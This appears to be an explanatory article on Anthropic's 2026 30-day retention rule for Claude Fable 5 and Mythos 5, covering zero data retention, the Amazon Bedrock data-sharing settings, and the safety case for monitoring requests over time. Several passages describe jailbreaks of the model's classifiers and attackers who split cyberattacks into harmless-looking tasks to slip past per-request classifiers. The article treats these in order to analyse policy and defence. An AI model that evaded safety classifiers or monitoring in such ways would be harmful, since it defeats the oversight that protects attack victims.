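# Privacy concerns over Anthropic's 30-day data retention policy for Claude Fable 5

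## What zero data retention is, and which companies relied on it

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most powerful language model it had made generally available, and announced that it would keep everything customers sent to the model and everything the model returned for 30 days. The rule also applied to business customers whose agreements ordinarily meant that Anthropic kept no copy. By the next day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model because of the requirement, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which cited The Verge. In late July, the Wall Street Journal described a wider backlash against Anthropic in Silicon Valley that included complaints about the retention rule.

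Those business customers stood to lose zero data retention (ZDR). Under ZDR, an AI company discards a customer's prompts and outputs after processing the request, with some listed exceptions. A prompt is everything the customer sends, including attached files and code, and an output is everything the model returns.

### What happens to a prompt

Companies that build Claude into their own software reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends a server the question, any files or code that go with it, and usually the earlier turns of the conversation. The model reads all of this and writes a response.

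While this goes on, smaller AI systems called safety classifiers score the customer's requests and the model's output for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they can stop the model from answering. If they block a request on Fable 5, it goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

After returning a response to the customer, Anthropic either stores the prompt and output or discards them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention (ZDR) as keeping no customer data at rest, meaning in storage, after Anthropic returns the response, except where it needs to in order to comply with the law or combat misuse.

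Under ZDR, the computers that run Claude still process each prompt to generate a response and score the text with classifiers. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results so that it can enforce its usage policy, but it doesn't keep a copy of the text that an intruder might steal or a court might demand. Without that copy, nobody can compare today's request with last week's, and Anthropic wanted the June rule to make such comparisons possible.

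### Retention before June 2026

Anthropic's terms differed by product. The periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses, its *How long do you store my data?* for consumers, and the API documentation for ZDR.

| Type of use | What Anthropic kept | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Business API, default terms | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Business chat products | Saved conversations | Until the user deleted them, then up to 30 days in back-end storage |
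| API or Claude Code under ZDR | No prompts or outputs at rest, outside the exceptions | Not applicable |
| Consumer plans (Free, Pro, Max) | Saved conversations | Until the user deleted them, then up to 30 days in back-end storage |
| Consumer plans, where the user allowed training | Conversations with identifying details removed | Up to 5 years |
| Any of these, after a flag for a policy violation | Prompts and outputs | Up to 2 years |

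For flagged conversations on ordinary business and consumer terms, Anthropic could also keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

Thirty days was therefore an old number. A business on the default API terms already left its prompts with Anthropic for up to that long. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the June change applied only to organisations that had ZDR, and consumers saw no difference. (The wording did shift a little. Under the default terms 30 days was a ceiling, whereas in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, it is a minimum.)

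Companies had to ask for ZDR, and Anthropic approved each one individually. It enabled ZDR for one organisation at a time, so a company that opened a second account had to arrange it again. Anthropic warns in its instructions for administrators that an employer's ZDR does not cover a developer who signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a personal account.

### What ZDR never covered

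ZDR covered only part of an approved customer's use of Claude. It applied to the basic message functions of the API and to Claude Code on an eligible business account, but not to the ordinary chat windows of the Team and Enterprise plans or to Console, the website where developers try out prompts and manage their accounts. It also didn't bind outside services. If Claude fetched a web page for a customer, the site's owner could log the request.

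Some API features also required storage. Anthropic kept documents uploaded through the Files API for reuse with Claude until the customer deleted them. It kept data from batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later, for 29 days. When Claude ran code in a container on Anthropic's servers, the container's data could be kept for up to 30 days. Anthropic treated using any of these features as the customer's choice to forgo ZDR for that data.

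Caching retained less data. Customers can specify the format of Claude's answers, and Anthropic stored that format description for up to 24 hours after its last use, but not the prompt or the answer. Customers who repeatedly send the same long prompt can have the system reuse earlier computation, for which Anthropic briefly held numerical representations of the prompt in memory, but not its text.

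The widest exception was for suspected misuse. If Anthropic's automated systems flagged a session as a policy violation, the company could keep the prompts and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. It could also keep data to meet a legal obligation. Well before Fable 5, then, ZDR customers were relying on those systems not to wrongly flag their work.

### Who relied on it

The evidence on which companies used ZDR is mostly indirect, and it is clearest for health care. Organisations once had to enable ZDR to process patient records through the Claude API in line with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. By early June 2026 Anthropic offered them a separate arrangement with encryption, access controls and audit logs, but a hospital supplier that had signed up earlier might well have built its compliance around ZDR.

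In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (2026), the attorney Richard Lutkus names law, medicine, finance and government as the fields with most reason to worry. He was writing for a security vendor's website and gives no count of affected firms. His list fits what Anthropic later disclosed. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic credits more than 100 customers with helping it design a replacement for the original rule. They come from financial services, health care, law, telecoms, manufacturing, retail and the public sector. Anthropic does not state that all of them had ZDR, but the presence of manufacturers and retailers suggests that the concern went beyond professions with a legal duty of confidence, to companies with ordinary trade secrets.

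### Why coding agents raise the stakes

For many companies the most valuable secret is their software, and coding agents send a great deal of it to the model. A chatbot user decides what to paste in, but a coding agent selects the files it needs for a task and sends their contents to the model. It opens more files as it makes changes and runs tests, so a long session can send much of a company's source code and design documents, along with any passwords or customer records developers have carelessly left in those files.

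Anthropic reported in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that the payments company Stripe had used the model to carry out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic did not say how many of those lines the model read, but cost would hardly have prevented it from reading them all. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, which are units of text about the size of a short word. At roughly ten tokens per line, sending the entire codebase once would cost about $5,000.

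Under ZDR, that code would pass through the servers without being stored, unless something triggered an exception. The Information wrote in June that the 30-day rule meant companies using Fable to write or edit code were in effect agreeing to let Anthropic store that data for a month.

### Buying from Anthropic and buying through a cloud platform

A company can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, which offer other companies' models alongside their own computing and storage. The choice affects who handles the prompts. When a customer buys directly, Anthropic is the "data processor", the legal term for a company that handles data on another's behalf, and ZDR is an agreement with Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor and its retention terms apply. A bank that already keeps its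 records with Amazon could therefore use Claude without having a second company hold its data.

A product's name doesn't reliably show whose retention policy applies. Claude Platform on AWS follows Anthropic's own policy, and its customers have to ask Anthropic for ZDR. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is also the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, while Google Cloud sells both a Google-managed and an Anthropic-managed form of Claude.

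The June rule applied on every platform, so customers could not avoid it by using a cloud provider. It was less clear where the retained data would be stored. Anthropic told Bedrock customers that it would stay in their AWS environment, but according to The Information, AWS told customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary once they opted in to retention.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the June withdrawal

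The rule began with two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day. They share one underlying model but differ in safeguards and access. Fable 5 is for general use, and its classifiers divert requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5 and, at launch, limited access to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. AWS (2026) described Mythos 5 to customers as the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers.

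According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no diversion, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. A user who got past Fable's classifiers would have had something close to Mythos 5, which helps explain why one retention rule covered both. Anthropic calls this tier of capability "Mythos-class" and any model subject to the rule a "Covered Model". The Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models remained available under ZDR, so a company with a ZDR agreement could refuse the new terms and keep using a weaker model.

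Customers had about three days to consider the policy before they lost access. On the evening of June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

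The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company cited its retention policy in its own defence, although the government had not complained about it. It argued that 30 days of data helped it research and counter jailbreaks, and admitted that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique. Fable 5 returned the next day with the 30-day rule still in place.

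### Timeline, June to November 2026

- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the 30-day rule takes effect.
- June 12: Anthropic withdraws both models after the US order.
- July 1: Anthropic restores general access to Fable 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement with the Trump administration as a fragile truce.
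- Late July: The Wall Street Journal reports on the backlash, in a story that also ran on July 29 as Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026). The change in retention policy was among the critics' complaints, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026).
- August 19: Anthropic's rival OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing, a system for spotting misuse across related requests while keeping ZDR, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).
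- August 20: Reuters reports that Anthropic plans to let businesses hold the retained data in their own cloud infrastructure. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objects that a mandatory copy would still exist.
- September 1: Anthropic announces that system under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offers eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 until it is ready.
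- November 23: Enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers, reports Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

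## Anthropic's June 2026 rule and its safety argument

Anthropic published the 30-day rule in three places on the day it released the models. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers it in one paragraph near the end. A help page for administrators gives the conditions, and a third page lists the models. The three pages agree on the main terms, but some of the wording differs, which matters to a company that has to tell its clients how long a copy of their data will exist.

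### The terms

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, on every platform that offered Mythos-class models. Anthropic said it was new for organisations that had ZDR in Claude Console, used Claude Code with ZDR under an Enterprise plan, or used Claude with ZDR through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry.

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for corporate technology buyers, the rule overrode zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements that customers had already negotiated, with no opt-out. Customers could still decline the models. ZDR customers who did nothing stayed on ZDR and had no access to Fable 5 until an administrator switched retention on.

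The product determined how much of a customer's company that switch affected. Customers buying directly from Anthropic set it for each workspace, a section of the account with its own settings, so a bank could open one workspace for Fable 5 and leave ZDR on in the others. On Foundry the setting covered a whole Azure subscription, and customers with ZDR had to create a second subscription. Anthropic offered to set up a separate test organisation for Claude Enterprise customers who did not want to change their main one.

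Anthropic's list of Covered Models rules out ZDR in any workspace "where Covered Models can be accessed". Under that wording, a developer who sends a question to Opus from a workspace with Fable access loses ZDR for that question too. Forrester read the change more narrowly, as voiding ZDR only for traffic to the Mythos-class models. A cautious company would have kept its most sensitive projects out of any workspace with Fable access.

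Anthropic promised not to use the stored data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. It said the safety purposes included finding and reducing the classifiers' mistakes, so the promise seems to allow Anthropic to improve classifiers with customers' text. Suspicion that Anthropic wanted the data for training persisted, and the company was still denying it in September.

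### How a model comes under the rule

Anthropic defines a Covered Model as one whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and "create elevated risk if misused". It lists software engineering, work by agents, scientific reasoning and cybersecurity as examples of such capabilities. Anthropic alone decides when a model qualifies, and the rule then applies to that model everywhere it is sold. The definition mentions capability thresholds but doesn't give a benchmark score or name a test, so a company can't work out in advance whether next year's Opus will qualify.

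So far, Anthropic has designated only Fable and Mythos models. It added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to the list on August 31 and the 5.2 versions on November 9. (Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group in April and counts as its first Mythos-class model, is not on the list.) No Opus, Sonnet or Haiku model had been added by November. But Anthropic designates models by capability, and cheaper models tend to catch up with the previous year's best, so a customer that stays on Opus to keep ZDR may still lose it later.

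### When Anthropic could keep the text longer

The administrators' page gives the period as 30 days, after which Anthropic deletes the data automatically. The list of Covered Models has given it as "at least 30 days" since the first day. The two are compatible if Anthropic deletes the data promptly on day 30. People searching for patterns of misuse need a minimum so that they can count on having a full month to search, while a law firm needs a maximum because it may have to tell a client the last date on which a copy could exist.

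In June, Anthropic could exempt text from deletion only if it was part of a safety investigation or if the law required Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic called such cases rare.

By July, Anthropic had reworded the first exception. In the July version of its administrators' page, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the exception covers data that Anthropic's automated systems have flagged. In November, the list of Covered Models still had the older wording, which referred to an investigation. An investigation suggests that somebody decided to look into an account, whereas software produces flags by itself, and some of them are wrong. Under the July wording, a false alarm could therefore be enough for Anthropic to keep a customer's text past 30 days.

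CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, a trade press article on the launch, gave the exception a limit of two years for interactions that the classifiers flag as possible policy violations. Anthropic's pages on the rule do not include that figure, but it matches the limit on an exception in Anthropic's general business terms that already applied to ZDR customers before June. It may not limit the new exception, since Anthropic does not state that a safety investigation must end within two years. The rule did make more text subject to the exception, because classifiers could now flag text days or weeks after the customer had sent it.

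### Who could read the stored text

Anthropic described its protections briefly on the administrators' page and published a technical white paper with more detail. Forrester told its clients that the paper also covered the circumstances in which Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days. The table lists the protections given on the administrators' page in June. Its threats and gaps are inferred from how such controls normally work.

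| Control | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access only after a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Employees browsing through conversations | A mistaken flag exposes harmless text |
| A small set of approved reviewers | Misuse of an ordinary employee's account, by its owner or an intruder | The reviewers' own accounts |
| Review software that prevents export, copying and downloading | A reviewer walking off with files | Handwritten notes, or a photograph of the screen |
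| A tamper-proof log of every access | Secret reading, and reviewers who try to hide it | The log records a breach but does not stop it |
| Customer-managed encryption keys, as an option | Theft of stored files, and further reading once the customer withdraws the key | Reading while the key is active |
| Automatic deletion | An archive that grows for years | The most recent month, and the exceptions |

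Encryption scrambles stored data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A customer who manages the key can usually cut off access by withdrawing it. But classifiers have to read the text to compare requests, so the key must stay active for as long as the monitoring runs. Only "eligible organizations" could manage their own keys or see audit logs of who had accessed their data, and the administrators' page did not define eligibility.

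The July rewording also affected these protections. The June text allowed access only after a flag for "potential serious harm" or at the customer's request. In July, Anthropic wrote that human review could happen only through a controlled path, and gave a flag for "potential harm", without the word "serious", as one example. It also removed the statement that reviewers' software prevented export, copying and downloading. The link to the white paper was gone by October, when Anthropic again revised its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

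A security officer who had approved Fable 5 in June because reviewers couldn't export anything would no longer have found that commitment on the page in July. This doesn't prove that Anthropic loosened the controls, since it may have kept the same software and shortened the description.

### The case for comparing requests

Anthropic's argument starts from an admitted weakness in its classifiers. External testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid competition without finding a universal jailbreak, one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic concluded that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could notice attackers before they did much damage.

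Noticing takes some kind of record, and from there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some misuse is visible in a single request, such as a plain request for an attack tool. Classifiers can block it on the spot, with or without ZDR.
2. Other misuse consists of many requests that look harmless one at a time. The warning sign may be repetition, the order of the tasks, or a sudden change in what an account is used for.
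3. A system that judges each request alone and then discards it has nothing to compare the next request with.
4. Anthropic therefore has to keep requests for a while and analyse them together, across sessions and across accounts.

In September, Anthropic added two points to its safety argument. It had seen criminals steal or misuse enterprise customers' credentials, which it said was hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. It was also now worried about agents that do damage on their own.

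The second and third steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is more open to argument, because a system can keep a score, a count or a short label for a request without storing its full text. Even if somebody has to store the text, that does not mean it has to be Anthropic.

### A stolen credential over nine days

The figures in this example are invented. A payments company's software sends Claude 400 requests a day using one credential, a secret code that identifies its account. A thief copies the credential and sends 12 more requests a day for nine days to prepare a break-in at another organisation. A classifier gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. None of the thief's 108 requests scores above 0.5, because each looks like ordinary technical work.

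If Anthropic judges each request alone and then discards it, the classifier allows all 108 requests, and each decision is reasonable given the information available.

Now suppose Anthropic keeps a window of past traffic and counts the requests that score above 0.3. About 2% of the company's ordinary requests do, or 8 on a typical day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the count varies from day to day) of 2.8. Half of the thief's requests also score above 0.3, which adds 6 a day and brings the typical daily count to 14.

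A count of 14 on a single day is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a count that high on about 3% of days. If Anthropic monitored 10,000 credentials like this one and raised an alarm at 14, it would get more than 300 false alarms every day.

Over nine days, the company's own work should produce about 72 such requests, with a standard deviation of 8.4, but the actual count is 126. A count more than six standard deviations too high would almost never happen by chance. The theft is easier to detect than on the first day because the thief's total has grown ninefold, while the random variation has only tripled.

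An investigator who reads the stored text can then see that 108 of the requests concern another organisation's network, not payments.

The alarm in this example needed only the scores, though. Anthropic already kept classifier results under ZDR, so it could in principle have run the same count without storing any prompts. But the scores alone would not have explained the extra requests, which might equally have come from the payments company's own security team testing its defences that week.

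Another, perhaps better, argument for keeping the text is that Anthropic can recheck it for newly discovered attacks. If Anthropic learns of a new kind of attack on the ninth day, it can train a classifier to recognise the attack and run it over the whole month's text. Scores from the first day reflect only what the old classifier was built to detect. This fits the reason Anthropic gave at launch, that the data would help it defend against "complex and novel attacks".

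Neither advantage determines who should hold the text. The payments company knows better than Anthropic whether it ordered a security test. Anthropic later accepted a version of this point in designing a system that stores the data with the customer and sends the customer the flags.

### False alarms and human review

Similar arithmetic shows why Anthropic wanted people to read some of what it stored. Suppose, again with invented figures, that classifiers check 10 million requests a day and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 10,000 false flags a day. If 100 of the day's requests are dangerous and the classifiers catch 95 of them, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A company that suspended accounts over a single flag would mostly suspend innocent customers.

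Reading every flag would not be practical either. At five minutes each, 10,000 flags would take more than 800 hours, or one eight-hour day of work for over a hundred people.

Grouping the flags by account shortens the list. If the 10 million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 1,000 each, an average account gets one false flag a day, so a single flag is weak evidence of misuse. If false flags fell at random, only about 37 accounts would collect five or more in a day, and a small team could review them all.

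False flags aren't random. A company that sells security software will constantly trigger a cybersecurity classifier and appear near the top of the list of flagged accounts every day. Someone has to look at what the company was doing, because counting more flags won't show that it is harmless.

Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to err on the side of caution, blocking some requests that it knew were probably harmless. According to Anthropic, the classifier it added after the June shutdown flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocking a request and flagging an account for review are separate decisions, so these false alarms don't show how many customers' prompts a person would read.

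This part of the argument was awkward for customers because less reliable classifiers would strengthen the case for human review but also lead reviewers to read more harmless text. Many of the companies Anthropic consulted over the summer accepted that a person should check flags. Those in regulated industries wanted that person to be one of their own employees, already cleared to see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

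### What the threat reports show

When Anthropic introduced the rule, it cited two investigations from 2025 in support, one into extortion and one into espionage. Both describe real, large-scale attacks.

The extortion case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A criminal used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and draft ransom demands ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Anthropic found the criminal through what it called ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts look for suspicious activity instead of waiting for an alarm. It then began work on a classifier for this kind of attack.

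The espionage case supports the argument more directly. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The group's software split its attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and combined the results across sessions. Anthropic says it eventually detected the group because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them.

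This is the pattern in the second step of Anthropic's argument, and it is hard to see how the investigators could have mapped the operation without stored records. However, a count of requests per account would have revealed part of it without any text, because at its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second.

The other cases in the August report show how varied detection can be:

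| Case | How Anthropic found it | Did it depend on stored prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese group attacking Vietnamese infrastructure over nine months | Ad hoc threat hunting | Probably |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio, Anthropic's automated tool for analysing usage while preserving privacy | Probably |
| North Korean workers holding remote jobs under false identities | Public reporting and intelligence shared privately | Not for the first lead |
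| North Korean group distributing malware | Automated checks on new accounts | No, since the group never sent a prompt |

Stored conversations have therefore helped Anthropic find and understand serious misuse. But the rule changed things only for ZDR accounts, so the relevant question is whether misuse was hiding in them. In describing the extortion and the espionage, Anthropic does not say that any of the accounts involved had ZDR. It evidently had plenty of their activity to study, which suggests that most of them did not have ZDR.

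There is also a practical reason to doubt that criminals had much access to ZDR. Anthropic approved it for one organisation at a time, so someone who opened an account under a false name could not simply switch it on. A criminal would more likely have used a credential stolen from a legitimate customer with ZDR.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, describes a case similar to the worked example but more severe. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole AI credentials during several break-ins. They used one stolen credential for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic does not say whether the credential's owner had ZDR, or whether stored prompts led to the discovery.

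The September report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. In the other cases, the criminals used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which remained available under ZDR. Anthropic credits Fable's safeguards with greatly limiting its use for attacks. That may be right, but Fable 5 was on general sale for only about nine weeks of the period, and the report does not separate the effect of retention from that of the blocking classifiers. Anthropic's best reply is that it designed the rule for what more capable models could do, and that waiting for a disaster on Fable 5 would have been a poor way to test it.

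### Research on patterns across requests

Less than a week before the launch, three Anthropic researchers published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the help the model had given and the actual or potential harm.

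An account's risk score correlated only weakly with the number of techniques it used (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and with its technical skill (0.28). If the most dangerous attackers had consistently used more techniques, or more advanced ones, it might have been enough to watch for those techniques request by request.

The espionage group from 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, though some low-risk accounts used more. The researchers thought the group stood out because it had linked the steps of an attack so that the AI could carry them out largely by itself. Guru and colleagues concluded that the highest-risk attackers often look ordinary when judged by the type and number of their techniques, and they proposed new signals for detecting multi-step attacks.

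That is good evidence that the connections between requests carry information, but it doesn't test retention. Anthropic had already caught all 832 accounts, and the researchers chose them because enough detail about them survived, so attackers who left no record could not appear in the sample. Some individual techniques were also useful signals. Accounts that used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network scored about ten points above the rest, and Anthropic was expanding its classifiers to catch techniques associated with high risk.

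Anthropic could directly test how much storing text for a month helps detect misuse by running the same detection system on traffic it already stores under its default terms. It would run the system on single requests, on scores alone, and on full text over a day, a week and a month, then compare how much known misuse each version caught. Neither the banned-accounts study nor the threat reports make that comparison.

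### Why 30 days

Without such a test, the choice of 30 days rests on judgement. The known cases do not point to a particular number. The stolen credential was in use for about three weeks, less than the retention period, but the campaign against Vietnam lasted nine months. Thirty days of records could still have exposed that campaign, because it was active in every month, but investigators could not have used them to reconstruct how it began.

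The worked example does not show how long the retention window should be either. After four days of data, the thief's activity would already have been more than four standard deviations above normal. A thief working at half that pace would have taken about 16 days to reach the same level. The right window depends on how patient attackers are and how much ordinary traffic varies, and Anthropic has published no figures on either.

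Forrester noted that the 30-day period lined up with a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now related. The connection looks thin, because by Forrester's own description the order concerned access to models, not to customers' prompts, and nothing in the retention rule gives the government access beyond what the law already requires.

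Anthropic more likely chose 30 days because it was already deleting ordinary API customers' prompts within that period. Its storage, deletion schedules and contract language were built around that limit, so applying it to ZDR customers would have been the easiest change to make in time for a launch.

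## Amazon Bedrock: prompts that left the cloud provider's boundary

Companies that bought Claude directly from Anthropic already trusted it with their prompts, if only for the seconds it took to process them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had promised companies using Claude through Amazon Bedrock that Anthropic would not see their prompts at all. For those customers, the 30-day rule lengthened retention and also brought in Anthropic, which they had deliberately kept out.

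### The promise before June

The promise depended on how Amazon runs other companies' models. In each Region, a geographical group of data centres, the Bedrock team owns one "deployment account" for each model maker. When Anthropic delivers a new Claude model, Amazon copies the software into that account and runs it there. Anthropic cannot access the account, so it cannot see the logs or customers' prompts and outputs, according to the Amazon documentation quoted in AWS re:Post's *Amazon Bedrock*, a thread on Amazon's question-and-answer site.

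Bedrock customers therefore did not depend on Anthropic to discard anything.

In *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, the software news site InfoQ credits the guarantee with getting Bedrock through procurement, legal review and security questionnaires. It quotes a health-care user who had chosen Bedrock because their organisation needed a contract covering patient data and had one with Amazon but not with Anthropic.

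### The new setting

On June 9, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to change a setting called the data retention mode. According to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon stored nothing under `none`. Under `default`, the model's own policy applied, and Amazon might keep some text to detect abuse but would not share it with the model's maker. Under `provider_data_share`, Amazon could keep the text and share it with the maker. A fourth value, `inherit`, used the setting from the next level up.

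Bedrock looks for a mode first in the project, a subdivision of a customer's account, then in the account, and finally in the model's own default. It takes the first value that isn't `inherit` and checks it against the modes the model accepts. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted only `provider_data_share`.

New accounts start at `inherit`, which for Fable 5 led to `default`, a retention mode not allowed for that model. Bedrock therefore rejected the request before the model read it. *How to Fix Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Error on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide by Amazon employee Fuentes, gives the error message as "data retention mode 'default' is not available for this model". Developers who selected Fable 5 in Claude Code through Bedrock got the same error and could not fix it by changing anything on their own machines.

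Bedrock has an older interface for sending requests, bedrock-runtime, and a newer one, bedrock-mantle. To opt in, Fuentes had to change the mode separately for each before Fable 5 became available. Amazon's web console had no button for this at launch, so administrators had to send a command. The instructions in Amazon's launch post initially gave the wrong name for the setting, and AWS corrected it later that day.

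If a company sets its account to `none` but opens a project for a research team and sets it to `provider_data_share`, the researchers can use Fable 5 and everybody else gets the error. Anyone allowed to edit a project can therefore override the account setting. To prevent this, the company needs a service control policy (a rule that applies across all its AWS accounts) that forbids any mode other than `none`.

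Amazon did not share Claude Opus 4.8 traffic with Anthropic in any mode, even when a project was set to `provider_data_share`. If Fable 5's classifiers declined a request and the customer had Opus 4.8 answer it instead, Opus's rules applied to the exchange with Opus. Fable's terms presumably still covered the original request, which had gone to Fable 5.

### Where the text went

Near the end of its launch post, AWS warned customers that once they opted in, their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary", meaning the systems that Amazon runs and secures for them. In a shorter notice for the same launch, AWS still described Bedrock as keeping customers' data within AWS.

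On June 10, the cloud security researcher Chris Farris pointed out for the security research firm Securosis (2026) that Anthropic's help page contradicted the warning. In July, Anthropic was still telling Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in AWS".

Farris suggested that both could be true if the files sit on Amazon's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read them there. The text would then have left Amazon's security boundary, because outsiders could read it, without leaving Amazon's data centres.

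Amazon's contract language makes that reading hard to defend. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared two versions of the AWS Service Terms. The August 20 version required customers of certain Anthropic models to consent to the transfer of their content and associated metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection. By consenting, they instructed Amazon to make the transfer, and Anthropic would process the data under its own agreement. The June documentation likewise described prompts and outputs as "shared with Anthropic" and retained for up to 30 days. Amazon removed the transfer clause from the September 1 version.

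From June 9 until the end of August, a customer should have relied on Amazon's warning, because its contract was with Amazon and allowed the text to go to Anthropic. Anthropic's statement did not match Amazon's terms until September 1.

It is less clear what Amazon sent during those weeks. In a later version of AWS's *Data retention*, updated by November, Amazon describes `provider_data_share` as a permission "that is not exercised" and says it does not share content with model makers "today", but it does not address the summer. Amazon may have passed customers' text to Anthropic in July, or it may have obtained permission to do so and never used it. A company that has to tell its own clients whether Anthropic ever held their data would need a direct answer from Amazon.

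### The criticism of Amazon

Farris argued that Amazon had been selling neutrality. Bedrock stood between companies and model makers, and if it simply passed prompts on to Anthropic, it became "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Customers had accepted the missing features to keep their prompts from Anthropic.

Under this argument, if Anthropic's reviewers can read flagged text, Anthropic is a sub-processor wherever the files were stored. A sub-processor handles data for the company that the customer hired to handle it. Customers who had approved Amazon now had to approve Anthropic too, which involves contract changes and paperwork. InfoQ also quotes a German practitioner on Reddit who called the requirement a deal breaker and guessed that many European companies would agree. This is only one anonymous comment, but it fits Farris's account of why European organisations had chosen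 Bedrock.

Farris was also concerned about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets authorities demand data from American companies even if they store it abroad. This concern is weaker than the rest because Amazon is also an American company, so European customers of Bedrock already faced such demands. Sharing text with Anthropic added a second company that could receive one. If Bedrock would not otherwise have stored the text, sharing it also created a record that authorities could demand.

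His complaints about the release itself are harder to answer. Amazon introduced the sharing mode with the models, without warning the people responsible for data governance. The launch post included copy-and-paste commands for turning sharing on, but the policy for blocking it across an organisation was in a subsection of the documentation that, according to Securosis, Amazon had not yet published at the time of the announcement. Amazon could have released the controls weeks earlier, since they did not depend on Fable 5 being available.

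Monitoring was also poor. AWS records administrative changes in a log called CloudTrail, which security tools scan for suspicious changes. The newer Bedrock interface recorded its events under a different source name from the older one, so a tool that checked only the older name would miss an administrator turning on sharing. Amazon's list of events logged by the newer interface didn't include the command that changed the mode for a whole account, and Farris advised customers to test whether it left a record.

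Fuentes notes that changing how a whole account handles data requires a specific permission, which keys created with minimal scope don't have. Farris therefore overstated the risk in writing that anyone with a key to the newer interface could make that change. The danger was mainly in companies that grant broad permissions, as many do.

### The case for Amazon

In Amazon's defence, Bedrock returned an error for Fable 5 until somebody with the right permission had agreed to the terms, so a company that ignored the launch shared nothing. Anthropic also set the requirement, and Amazon's practical alternative was not to offer the model.

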